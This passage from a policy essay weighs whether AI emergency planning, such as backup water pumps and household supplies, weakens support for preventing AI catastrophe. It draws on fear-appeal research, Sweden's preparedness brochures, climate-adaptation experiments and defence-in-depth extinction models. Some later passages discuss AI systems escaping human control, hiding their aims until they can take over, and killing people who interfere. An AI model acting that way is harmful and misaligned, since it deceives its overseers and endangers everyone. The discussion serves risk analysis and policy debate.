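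Witte's critical point is the level at which threat begins to outweigh efficacy. Suppose a householder rates the threat of a long power cut at 5 out of 10 and his ability to cope at 6. He buys a torch and some tinned food. Alarming news reports then raise his threat rating to 8, but he learns nothing new about what to do. According to the model, he may now give up preparing, even though he is more frightened.

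A government leaflet might warn that an AI-driven cyberattack could cut off water and card payments for several days, and advise each household to store drinking water and keep some cash in small notes. A reader who finds the warning credible can easily believe that stored water will help and that he can fill a few containers, so the model predicts that he will fill them. If the leaflet says only that AI systems may escape human control within a few years, with catastrophic results, it gives a reader who believes it nothing to do. The model predicts that he will decide the warning is hype or stop reading about the subject.

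Adding "write to your member of parliament and ask for a licensing law" would help somewhat. Anyone can write a letter, but the reader may well doubt that one letter makes any difference.

The model doesn't establish whether either leaflet would falsely reassure people. Researchers using it count a message as successful if people follow the recommendation, so a reader who stored water and then stopped worrying about AI altogether would count as a success, even though stored water does nothing about an AI system that has taken permanent control.

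Witte's framework also handles political action badly. She lists angry protests by people living near a nuclear reactor, alongside denial, as a way of controlling fear. But a protest that closed the reactor would remove the danger, which iodine tablets cannot do. The framework suits advice that individuals can follow at home, but much of AI safety depends on decisions that people can influence only by acting together.

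### Warnings without instructions

Witte's most disputed prediction is that a frightening message can backfire if people see no effective response. The largest review of the evidence, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues' 2015 meta-analysis *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. The studies compared people who had seen a frightening message with people who had seen a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was modest, at 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. If the scores are normally distributed, the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

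Frightening messages worked better when they told people what to do and assured them that it would help. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which such messages backfired, even without this advice. Their findings suggest that the second AI leaflet would be weak but harmless.

Gerjo Kok and other Dutch psychologists disagreed. In a 2013 review, Peters, Ruiter and Kok included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. Very few studies qualified, and in those a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Kok and his colleagues later called the belief in fear appeals false, and several researchers published replies. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the argument is decades old and has also divided institutions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours frightening messages,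 while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Asking people what they intend to do is much easier than finding out whether they did it. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured behaviour, and in that study a frightening flipchart led no more people to get a tetanus vaccination than a plain version did.

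Warnings sometimes backfire, though this seems to be unusual. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. The safest conclusion is that a warning without a usable instruction wastes much of the attention it attracts but probably drives only a few people into denial. *Misinformation lingers in memory* also notes that frightening messages seem to work better for something people do once than for something they must keep doing. That is mildly encouraging for household preparedness, since people only need to buy a water container once, although they must remember to change the water.

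### What leads households to prepare

*Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2012) reports a telephone survey of 3,300 American households, conducted in 2007 and early 2008. The average household had taken 1.2 of four precautions: making an emergency plan, stockpiling supplies, buying safety equipment and copying important documents.

The best predictor of how many precautions people took was whether they knew others who had taken precautions. For each additional kind of precaution they had seen others take, people had taken about a third of a precaution more themselves, after allowing for other factors. Having received specific advice about what to do also mattered, though about half as much. So did believing that the precautions worked. Looking for more information and talking it over with other people had a smaller effect.

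Wood and colleagues concluded that campaigns should tell people what to do and spend less time describing the risk. The first recommendation is well supported, but the second goes beyond their data, because their analysis did not include how likely people thought a disaster was or how much they feared one.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Cautious people tend to have cautious friends, and someone who has just stocked a cupboard is more likely to notice that a neighbour has done the same. Only 35 per cent of eligible households took part, and the researchers had to rely on what people said they had done. Even so, it is plausible that example matters, because most people have never been through a disaster and a neighbour's full cupboard shows them that preparing is normal and not very difficult.

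Other people's example can also mislead. People who had seen others take precautions were more likely to think the precautions effective, but a neighbour's purchase is poor evidence that something works. The survey's safety equipment category included gas masks and duct tape. If everyone on a street bought a useless gadget to protect themselves from rogue AI, they might reassure one another even without government advice. An official leaflet that says plainly what does and does not work could then reduce false reassurance.

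### The false alarm in Hawaii

On the morning of 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency mistakenly sent an alert warning of an incoming ballistic missile and telling people to take shelter. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. The false alarm gave researchers a rare record of what people do when they think a nuclear attack may be minutes away.

*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, a CDC study, sorted that morning's Twitter messages by theme, using more than 14,000 of them according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019). During the alert, people tried to work out what was happening, asked whether the threat was real, passed the warning on and told their families they loved them. Some wrote that they were crying. After the correction, many were furious with the authorities, and others complained that they had not known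 what to do. The alert had told people to take shelter, but that instruction doesn't help much if they don't know where to go.

Psychologists at the University of California, Irvine examined 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people, from six weeks before Hawaii's false missile alert to eighteen days after it. The university's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert* reports that expressed anxiety rose by 3.4 per cent every fifteen minutes until the correction, or about 9 per cent in total. For some people it stayed high for at least two days. The correction did not calm everyone, partly because some users did not know whether to believe it.

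A 9 per cent rise seems small for people who thought they might die, which suggests that the wording of tweets is a crude measure of fear. People who were hiding with their children may also not have been tweeting. But both studies fit the older research on disasters, since people were frightened and spent much of the time checking and sharing information. The studies also suggest that false alarms do harm, because an agency that has sent one, about a missile or about AI, has given people a reason to doubt its next warning.

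### Sweden's brochures

Advice posted to households when there is no emergency is a different case. Sweden's 2018 campaign is the closest recent precedent for the British and Irish campaigns of 2026. In May 2018 the Swedish civil contingencies agency, MSB, sent 4.8 million households a 20-page brochure called *Om krisen eller kriget kommer* ("If Crisis or War Comes"). It covered forest fires, storms, cyberattacks and war, and included tips on what to keep at home. Sweden had last distributed such a brochure in 1987.

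The brochure astonished foreign newspapers but not most Swedes. *En bomb i brevlådan eller ett blad bland andra?* ("A bomb in the letterbox or one leaflet among others?"; Näslund, Skoglund and Ström, 2019) summarises a survey of 5,760 people conducted a month after the mailing. Two-thirds had a positive view of the brochure, and the point they remembered best was that they would be responsible for themselves in a crisis. Näslund and colleagues separately questioned 33 readers, most of whom had read only part of the brochure. Fourteen called the information important and seven called it frightening, though the question had given both words as examples.

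In *Staten som kommunikatör* ("The state as communicator"), Brommesson and Bengtsson (2019) provide the best evidence on reassurance, because they questioned the same people just before the campaign and two weeks after it. Afterwards, people assigned more responsibility for preparedness to everyone involved, including ordinary citizens. Their trust in the authorities and in the authorities' preparations stayed at a middling level. If the brochure had persuaded readers that the government had everything under control, trust should have risen. Fear did not increase generally, although people became more afraid of severe power cuts and attempts to destabilise democracy. The study had no comparison group and covered only two weeks, so it could have missed slow or small changes.

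In a survey that MSB (2019) published a year after the mailing, 63 per cent said the brochure had made them think more about how they would manage in a crisis, but only 22 per cent had improved their supplies at home. The rest most often said that they planned to do it later (34 per cent) or that they thought the risk of crisis or war was tiny. Those who thought the risk was tiny never got past the first step of Witte's model. Those who planned to do it later seem to have accepted the whole message but put off acting on it, which her model does little to explain.

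MSB sent out a new version, *Om krisen eller kriget kommer* (2024), in November 2024, more than two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It begins with war, terrorism and cyberattacks, then introduces advice on how to prepare and what to do, so it is the kind of message Witte recommends. In its follow-up survey, *Undersökning visar* (2025), MSB asked people some of the same questions before and after the mailing.

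| Share of respondents who | September 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| know where to find advice on preparing | 58% | 68% |
| know how prepared Sweden is for crisis and war | 30% | 38% |
| plan to improve their own preparedness | 57% | 63% |

This time 39 per cent said they had felt worried when the brochure arrived, compared with 24 per cent in 2018. The most common feeling was still responsibility, at 45 per cent. Worry and plans to prepare were therefore both fairly common, as one would expect if the advice seemed usable. But the figures don't show whether the worried people were the ones making plans, and many people didn't carry out the plans they made after the earlier brochure. The respondents came from a web panel with too few people over 65 to report their answers separately.

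The brochure probably did not cause all of the worry. In January 2024, ten months before it arrived, speakers at a Swedish defence conference publicly warned that war might come. MSB's *Undersökning om allmänhetens reaktioner efter skarpa krigsuttalanden* (2024) found that the warnings left 38 per cent of people more worried. One person in three had begun to think more about supplies at home, and downloads of the old brochure jumped. It was useful that MSB already had instructions to give the frightened people who went looking for them.

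*Medborgarengagemang i hemberedskap i kampanj- och kristider* (2024), a study from the University of Gothenburg, found that the people who engaged most with official preparedness advice were those experts already considered best able to cope without help. A campaign can therefore raise average preparedness nationally while doing little for a low-income tenant with no storage space. This is a good argument for backup pumps, which also protect people who never read preparedness leaflets.

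### Calm and support for prevention

Sweden's brochures worried a large minority of readers and left many others calm, but there is no good evidence that they made people feel safer than before. Advice is most likely to calm people who are already frightened and have no action to take. In the weeks after the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986, for example, several European governments told citizens that their country's own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear sites in which 11 per cent of respondents wanted information about the risk of an accident, 40 per cent wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and another 43 per cent wanted information about preventing accidents and about the effects of radiation.

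Officials had tried to make the threat seem smaller when people mainly wanted to know what anyone could do about it. Such reassurance lowers fear without making anyone safer, which makes it much closer than a list of supplies to what critics of protective planning worry about. An AI company that tells the public its models are under control is doing the same thing, unless it can show that they are. A leaflet about water and cash is less likely to mislead if it includes a warning that neither would help against a permanent loss of control.

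Even when advice does calm people, they may want just as much prevention as before. A woman who has stored water may sleep better and still think that the company responsible for the danger should not have released its model. She has no reason to change her mind, because a week without running water would still be miserable. Fear is also an unreliable source of support for prevention. If Witte is even partly right, some people who are terrified and feel helpless will avoid the subject altogether, including any petition about it, while calmer people might be more willing to sign.

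## Experiments on whether protection weakens support for prevention

Climate researchers were the first to test the displacement claim directly, by telling some people about protection and then asking how strongly they supported prevention. Information about adapting to climate change has mostly left support for emission cuts unchanged or raised it slightly. Information about removing carbon from the air, or about cheap alternatives to a carbon tax, has sometimes lowered it. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on AI emergency plans.

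### The taboo on adaptation

In the 1980s policymakers discussed adaptation as an ordinary response to climate change. By 1992 Al Gore, soon to be American vice-president, was calling it a kind of laziness and "an arrogant faith in our ability to react in time". Many advocates of emission cuts came to see adaptation as something that would only encourage more emissions.

In the *Nature* commentary *Climate change 2007*, Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) called for an end to this "taboo". According to ASU News' *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming*, they argued that building resilient societies and encouraging sustainable development would do more for people on a warming planet than cutting emissions alone. In *LA Times on Adaptation*, Pielke (2008) called the belief that support for adaptation must reduce support for emission cuts one of the "most insidious assumptions" in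 the debate.

Gore eventually changed his mind. "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention," he told *The Economist*, as quoted in Pielke's *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*. His stated reason was that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. This is a good reason to pay for sea walls, but it has no bearing on whether they make voters less interested in closing coal plants.

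### Telling people about adaptation

Researchers had two predictions to test. Risk compensation, the idea behind Peltzman's work on car safety, implies that people who hear about sea walls will find climate change less threatening and care less about emissions. The opposite prediction, risk salience, is that hearing about sea walls reminds people that the sea is rising and makes them care more about emissions.

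Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014), in *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*, asked one group, but not a second, about sea-level rise and how their own community might adapt to it. The first group was more willing to cut personal emissions, for example by flying less, whether or not its members believed in climate change. The effect on general support for emission cuts was less certain.

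This supports risk salience, but the questions reminded people of the danger as well as the protection, and the reminder of danger alone may have been enough. In Victoria University of Wellington's *Perceptions of sea-level rise in Wellington City and Kapiti Coast districts* (2012), residents given information about sea-level rise were generally more concerned and more supportive of action than those given none, although most of the differences were small. A leaflet about an AI emergency would also mention both the danger and the protection, so the combined effect is useful to know, but it doesn't show how much the protective advice contributes.

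For *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (2015), Carrico, Truelove and colleagues gave people one of three versions of a news article about an irrigation technology. The versions presented the same technology as a way to improve efficiency, reduce emissions or make farms less vulnerable to drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than moderates who read either of the others, and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment did not reproduce this result. Neither experiment found that discussing adaptation reduced concern about climate change or support for emission cuts.

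Subsidising irrigation equipment is an easy test, however, because the same machine can save water and cut emissions, and nobody had to accept a petrol tax. Later summaries also omit that the result applied only to moderates and did not recur, which makes it sound more general than it was.

A British experiment in the summer of 2014 measured support for less comfortable policies, such as higher fuel taxes. All 800 participants first read the same warning about storms, heatwaves, floods and droughts. They then read about either adaptation or emission cuts, carried out by either individuals or the government. The researchers measured belief in climate change, perceived threat, general attitudes to emission cuts, support for particular policies and willingness to act. They also asked directly whether people would worry less about emissions if the government took steps to adapt.

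On average, the type of text made no significant difference to any of these measures. But people who were initially less concerned about climate change were more likely to believe in it and more supportive of policies to cut emissions after reading about adaptation than after reading about emission cuts. A plausible explanation is that supporting flood defences did not mean accepting new taxes or giving up their cars, so they had less reason to reject the accompanying warning about climate change.

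People who were already concerned tended to respond better to the text about emission cuts. The researchers acknowledged that emphasising adaptation might therefore lose some of these people's support, but expected them to hear plenty about emission cuts elsewhere. This could matter for AI, because a movement for prevention depends on people who are already worried. But the differences were small compared with the effect of people's existing views. Everyone read about either emission cuts or adaptation, so the experiment could not show how either text compared with the warning alone.

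In 2021, Urban and colleagues published five experiments run in four countries. *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti, 2025) reports that thinking about adaptation first improved attitudes to emission cuts in two of the five. Thinking about emission cuts first did not change attitudes to adaptation. This is weak support for risk salience, but none of the experiments supported the displacement claim.

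Byfuglien and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers. One group watched a ninety-second video that presented cover crops, grown to protect and improve the soil, as a way to adapt to climate change. A second group watched a video that presented them as a way to reduce emissions, and a third group watched nothing. The researchers then asked everyone about a national agreement to cut farming emissions and store more carbon in the soil.

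In the group that saw no video, 54 per cent supported the agreement, compared with 66 per cent after the emissions video and 75 per cent after the adaptation video. The adaptation video also made farmers more concerned about the local effects of climate change, as risk salience predicts. But the gap between 75 and 54 per cent probably overstates the video's effect. Before the videos were shown, support in the adaptation group already averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.5 in the group that saw no video. That difference of about 0.3 points was small enough to have arisen by chance, but the difference afterwards was only about 0.45 points. Support also did not differ significantly between the two video groups, so some of the effect may have come from watching any video about farming and the climate.

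The researchers then checked government records to see who had applied for a cover-crop subsidy. About half of the farmers had said they intended to apply, but only 16 per cent did, with almost no difference between the groups. The adaptation video had neither discouraged nor persuaded them to act. Many Swedes who planned to improve their supplies at home after the 2018 brochure did not do so either, so the gap between intention and action is not limited to farmers.

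### Carbon removal

Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air, for example with machines. It seems a more obvious substitute for emission cuts than a sea wall does, because it appears to undo the damage. Kim Wolske, who helped run an experiment on carbon removal, told EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, that proposals for it might make people think either that the situation must be serious or that somebody has found a solution.

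In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (2017), Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues tested this on 984 American adults. Reading about some forms of carbon removal, or about carbon removal in general, made climate change seem less threatening, which was associated with less support for policies to cut emissions.

The researchers call this an indirect effect, which is weaker evidence than it may sound. Suppose reading about carbon removal lowers the perceived threat by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and people who rate the threat one point lower also rate their support for emission cuts half a point lower. The indirect effect is then 0.2 times 0.5, or a loss of 0.1 points of support. The researchers assigned the reading at random, so the experiment can show that the reading lowered the perceived threat. They did not assign people's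 sense of threat at random, so some other difference between worried and unworried people could explain why their support for policies differs. The reading could also raise support in another way, perhaps by making action seem less hopeless, and cancel out the loss.

The same four researchers, including Hart and Campbell-Arvai, later examined whether results in this field disagreed because of how researchers described the technologies. The summary from the university's Ford School gives the main finding in its title, *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support*. The 2017 result is therefore better evidence that displacement can happen than that it usually happens.

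### Replacing a tax with a nudge

The clearest displacement comes from an experiment on nudges rather than protection. A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding or taxing anything. One example is a default that signs households up for renewable electricity unless they opt out. Some economists worried that governments would adopt nudges and neglect stronger policies. Richard Thaler, who helped popularize nudges, pointed out that the only reference anyone gave for this worry was a newspaper opinion piece. Loewenstein, who had co-written that piece, tested the worry with Hagmann and Ho in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*. They write that Thaler's remark helped prompt the study.

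In the first experiment, 201 people considered a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Half could only accept or reject the tax. The other half could also choose a nudge toward renewable electricity, and could adopt both policies, either one or neither. Support for the tax was 70 per cent in the first group and 55 per cent in the second. Since nobody had to give up the nudge to get the tax, some people evidently thought the nudge made the tax unnecessary.

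The table lists the level of support for the carbon tax in all six experiments. In the first three, people considered the tax either alone or together with a nudge. In the other three, they decided on the tax either before or after the nudge.

| Experiment | Tax alone or first | Nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 55% |
| Second, tax described mildly | 72% | 63% |
| Second, tax described as costly | 46% | 38% |
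| Third, renewable electricity nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Third, retirement savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Fourth | 61% | 43% |
| Fifth, graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Sixth | 70% | 60% |

The differences in the second and sixth experiments could each be due to chance, but support fell every time the nudge concerned energy. In the third experiment, a nudge to save for retirement had no effect on support for the carbon tax, presumably because saving for retirement doesn't address climate change. This result ruled out the possibility that people simply dislike adopting two policies at once.

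In the fifth experiment, more than half of the 641 participants said they had held jobs in which they influenced public policy, and their support for the tax still fell by 17 points. They also rated the nudge as slightly more effective than the tax, although the researchers consider the tax far more effective at reducing emissions.

In the sixth experiment, some people learned that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions. In this group, 72 per cent supported the tax, about the same as when people decided on the tax first, and support for the nudge stayed at about 80 per cent. Telling people that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes worked about as well. Displacement was fairly easy to prevent without turning people against the nudge, at least in a survey.

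### Frightening remedies

In one experiment, people who had heard about a form of geoengineering paid for more carbon offsets than people who had not, even though geoengineering's large promise might be expected to cause even more displacement. Merk and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, told some of their more than 650 German participants about a proposal to spray tiny particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. They then gave everyone a chance to pay for offsets.

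The data suggest that participants saw the particles as a threat. Someone who learns that scientists are considering dimming the sun may well spend a few euros on offsets to help make that unnecessary. A strength of the experiment is that it measured what people did with money, but buying an offset is a private choice and much easier than accepting a new tax.

### Why the results differ

Three conditions seem to determine whether protection displaces prevention in these experiments. People must see the measure as a substitute for prevention, it must make the danger seem smaller, and it must look cheap and good enough. A sea wall usually meets none of these conditions. People don't expect it to stop droughts, it reminds them of the flood risk, and it is expensive. The renewable electricity nudge, by contrast, costs almost nothing, and people believed it would work as well as the tax.

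This explanation has some direct support, since displacement disappeared when the nudge concerned another problem and when people learned how little the nudge would achieve. The part about perceived threat is less certain because it depends mainly on comparing separate experiments with different participants and questions, but it fits the direction of the results. Reading about carbon removal made people less worried, while the Norwegian adaptation video made farmers more worried.

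Unlike protection, nudges and carbon removal act on the cause of the problem, the amount of carbon in the air, so people have some reason to consider them alternatives to a tax. The adaptation experiments are better evidence about protection, and they found no average loss of support for prevention. Critics of AI emergency plans therefore can't assume that carbon tax experiments on measures such as renewable electricity defaults also apply to protections such as backup water pumps.

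But some AI measures would look more like the default nudge. A switch that supposedly lets the government shut down any rogue AI system would be more likely to displace prevention than a plan to keep pumps running by hand for a week, because the switch sounds like a complete answer. The pump plan obviously leaves most of the danger in place, and it reminds residents that someone might attack the waterworks. Gruetzemacher's proposals include physical switches for energy infrastructure, which could be worth having. The experiments suggest that officials should explain the limits of such a switch whenever they describe it, since people who learned the limits of the nudge went on supporting both policies.

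Views about AI policy may also be easier to change than views about climate policy. People have argued about carbon taxes for decades, and in the British experiment participants' existing concern about the climate mattered far more than the text they read. Many people have never considered whether AI developers should need a licence. Reading about an AI plan could therefore change support for prevention more than reading a climate text, in either direction.

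### Extinction headlines and present harms

The closest large experiments on AI tested a different concern, raised by some critics, that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who read news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI.

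The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which had concerned them more to begin with. So greater concern about one danger from AI does not seem to reduce concern about another.

This result weakens one version of the displacement claim, in which a public plan for cyberattacks uses up attention that people would otherwise give to loss of control. It does not test the version that matters most here, because Hoes and Gilardi compared two dangers, and an emergency plan is a response to a danger. A headline about extinction offers no remedy, so it gives readers no reason to relax, but a plan might. People can also worry about a danger without supporting a law to address it.

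### The missing experiment

A good experiment would show people an AI emergency plan and then measure their support for regulation or a pause. It should begin by giving most participants the same short account of what AI systems might do, including both a cyberattack on the water supply and a permanent loss of control. This avoids the problem in Evans and colleagues' experiment, where only one group was reminded of the danger. The participants would then divide at random into four groups:

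- People in the first group read nothing more.
- The second group reads a plan to restore water and payments, with a plain statement that it would not help against a permanent loss of control.
- The third group reads the same plan without that statement, under a headline saying that the government is ready for an AI emergency.
- A fourth group reads a flood plan of the same length, to check whether any competent-looking government document has the same effect.

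A fifth group would read nothing, not even the account of the danger. Most people who receive a leaflet in the post were not thinking about rogue AI beforehand, so comparing this group with the second would show the effect of the whole leaflet. Comparing the first group with the second would show the effect of the plan alone. Comparing the second with the third would show whether an honest description prevents displacement, as it did with the nudge.

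All participants would then say whether they supported a law requiring safety tests before release, and whether they supported a pause in training more capable systems. The questions should mention drawbacks, such as slower medical research or higher prices, because a policy with no drawbacks is easy to support. Researchers should ask about each policy separately before asking anyone to divide a budget between prevention and protection. With a fixed budget, people can give more to one only by giving less to the other, so the task would produce displacement even among people who want more of both.

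The researchers should also ask how likely and how serious each danger seems. Participants might be right to worry less about a week without water, but they would be falsely reassured if they worried less about a permanent loss of control. The researchers could then test the reassurance and displacement claims separately, and see whether one effect leads to the other.

An experiment on whether seeing a protective plan reduces support for an AI testing law would need to be large. Suppose 60 per cent of people who have not seen a plan support the law. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 55 per cent, at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group. Detecting a fall to 58 per cent would take about 9,500 in each group. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found a difference with only 201 people because the difference was so large.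 An AI experiment of that size could easily miss a loss of support big enough to defeat a bill, so finding no loss would not show that the plan was harmless.

Asking the same people again after a month or two would show whether the effect lasts. It would also be worth giving them a chance to act, for example by messaging their representative or donating part of their payment to a group campaigning for or against regulation. The case of the Norwegian farmers is a good reason not to rely on stated intentions.

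### Citizens, ministers and companies

Even this experiment would measure only what citizens want. Ministers and officials can displace prevention without any change in public opinion, by moving staff away from it or using a protective plan as an excuse to reject a law. The survey of policy school graduates is the closest evidence about such people, but its respondents did not face lobbyists or have to balance a budget.

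Governments might also react differently from individuals because they have to consider each other. In some game-theoretic models, if one country can credibly threaten to use geoengineering, others may cut their own emissions more to make it unnecessary. This is the national version of Merk's result, though nobody has observed it. Household advice and water pumps have no obvious equivalent effect because they do not threaten anyone.

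Companies are harder still to study this way, because few people make the decisions and they have a lot of money at stake. Researchers could track what governments and companies do before and after they adopt a plan, and compare the changes with those in governments and companies that have no plan. But a government that prepares for an AI emergency probably already takes AI more seriously than one that doesn't, and is more likely to regulate it anyway. A simple comparison could therefore make planning seem to help prevention even if planning had weakened it.

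## The argument that protection is worthless without prevention

Even if protective planning never cost prevention a vote or an engineer, critics would still have another objection, which is that the plans won't work. This futility claim has three premises:

1. Some AI catastrophes are unrecoverable.
2. These account for most of the expected loss from AI, which is the harm each possible disaster would do multiplied by its probability.
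3. Once such a catastrophe has begun, nothing people do can stop it or repair the damage.

If all three premises are true, protection cannot reduce most of the harm that AI might cause. It could still save many lives in the remaining disasters, so it would not be worthless. Anyone who wants governments to stop making protective plans therefore needs a further premise, either that the money would do more good in prevention or that the plans weaken prevention.

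### Why there may be no second try

People have learned to live with fires, epidemics and car crashes largely by trial and error, limiting the damage when something goes wrong and then writing better rules. The emergency manager's cycle, in which recovery from one flood leads to better prevention of the next, also assumes that people survive to apply what they learned. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that trial and error cannot work for a disaster that leaves no survivors, so people have to foresee it and act before it happens. In a summary that appears in Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he wrote that such risks have "a cluster of features that make ordinary risk management unworkable".

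Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* defines the term to include the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development, so a permanent loss of control to AI could also count.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied the argument to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think people would lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Developers can learn from the failures of today's systems because those failures are survivable. But at some point a system may become strong enough to take over, and safety methods developed on weaker systems would then have to work on it the first time.

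A commenter on the LessWrong post *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* agreed that the two situations differ, but thought they might be alike in the ways that matter. He pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He is right that a difference alone doesn't show a safety method will fail. But a machine has no reason to behave differently in Australia, whereas an AI system that had been hiding its aims might change its behaviour once it could win.

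MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. It calls for governments to stop anyone from building the system.

The most direct statement of the futility claim comes from David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal and the head of Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks. A January 2026 study published more than 200 essays by experts who were asked how people and societies could become resilient to AI. Krueger (2026) objected that the questions seemed to assume humans would continue to exist. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in about five years unless something changes. He thinks extinction could be more likely than not, and that it might come quickly, through a rogue system, or gradually, as people lose power. He wrote that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless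 if humanity goes extinct", and called for an international ban on developing more powerful systems.

That sentence is true, but it is also true of schools and cancer research, and nobody concludes that governments should stop funding them. Even by Krueger's estimate, there is a substantial chance that humanity survives, and the survivors will need working water pumps. He also concedes that measures other than a ban may reduce the risk, though not to a level he would accept. If his estimate of the danger is right, his essay is a good argument for putting a ban first.

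Other researchers with similar fears leave recovery out altogether, much as the doctors of the 1980s did when they called prevention the only treatment for nuclear war. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom lists three main ways to avoid an AI apocalypse. Technical obstacles might halt progress, giving AI systems harmless goals might turn out to be easy, or governments might impose a moratorium. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), who was chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50 per cent, though he doesn't claim precision. He expects the main disagreements about the danger to last until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now.

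### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a way to work out when protection is futile. It divides an extinction into three steps, in which a catastrophe starts, becomes global, and then kills everyone. Prevention acts on the first step, response on the second, and resilience on the third. The paper uses "resilience" narrowly, for whatever stops a global catastrophe from killing the survivors.

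If c is the probability that the catastrophe starts, g the probability that it becomes global once it has started, and e the probability that it kills everyone once it is global, then the probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e.

Suppose the three probabilities are 10, 20 and 10 per cent. These numbers are only for illustration.

| Case | Starts (c) | Becomes global (g) | Kills everyone (e) | Extinction (p) |
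|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Better prevention | 5% | 20% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Better response | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Better resilience | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.1% |
| No one can survive a global catastrophe | 10% | 20% | 100% | 2% |
| Response is hopeless too | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The probability of extinction falls in the same proportion as any one of the three factors, so halving any factor halves the probability. Taking five percentage points off c halves it, but taking five points off g reduces it only to 0.15 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times with their budget.

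If e stays at 100 per cent whatever anyone does, bunkers and food stocks cannot prevent extinction. But response is still as useful as prevention, since halving either c or g would cut the probability of extinction from 2 to 1 per cent. Protection as a whole is futile against extinction only in the last row, where g is also stuck at 100 per cent and the probability of extinction is the probability that the catastrophe starts. The futility claim therefore assumes both that nobody can contain an AI catastrophe and that nobody can survive one.

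Planners should sometimes spend nothing on a layer of defense. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would put no money into containing the damage and would spend it on deflecting asteroids and securing the food supply.

They also apply the model to an AI system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its aims. Unlike an asteroid, a hostile AI system could anticipate survivors' plans and search their hiding places, so it is reasonable to assume that e would be close to 100 per cent. The value of g is much less certain. If one improvement in an algorithm made the system overwhelmingly powerful, there would be few chances to intervene, but if it gained power through a long series of smaller steps, people might be able to interrupt one of them.

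For most dangers, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending substantial amounts on all three layers, because the first few million pounds spent on each usually achieve more than the last few. This advice applies only to large budgets. A government with a small budget may do better to spend it all on whichever layer is cheapest to improve.

The model measures only extinction, so it doesn't count people saved in a smaller disaster. In the first row of the table, a catastrophe that somebody survives is 49 times as likely as extinction. The model also leaves out how the layers affect each other, including displacement. If a better response plan halved g but made developers so careless that c doubled, the probability of extinction would not change.

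### How much displacement would cancel the benefit

A simple calculation shows how much displacement it would take for protection to do more harm than good. It is an illustration, and it leaves out what protection costs. Let r be the share of the expected loss from AI that comes from recoverable disasters, and let f be the fraction of that loss that protection removes. Protection then reduces the total expected loss by rf. Suppose it also raises the chance of every kind of catastrophe by a proportion x. The new expected loss is (1 − rf)(1 + x) times the old one, so protection breaks even when

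x = rf / (1 − rf).

The table assumes that protection removes half of the recoverable loss, so f is 0.5.

| Recoverable share of expected loss (r) | Largest increase in the chance of catastrophe before protection does net harm | A 10% chance could rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 14.3% |
| 30% | 18% | 11.8% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 10.26% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 10.005% |

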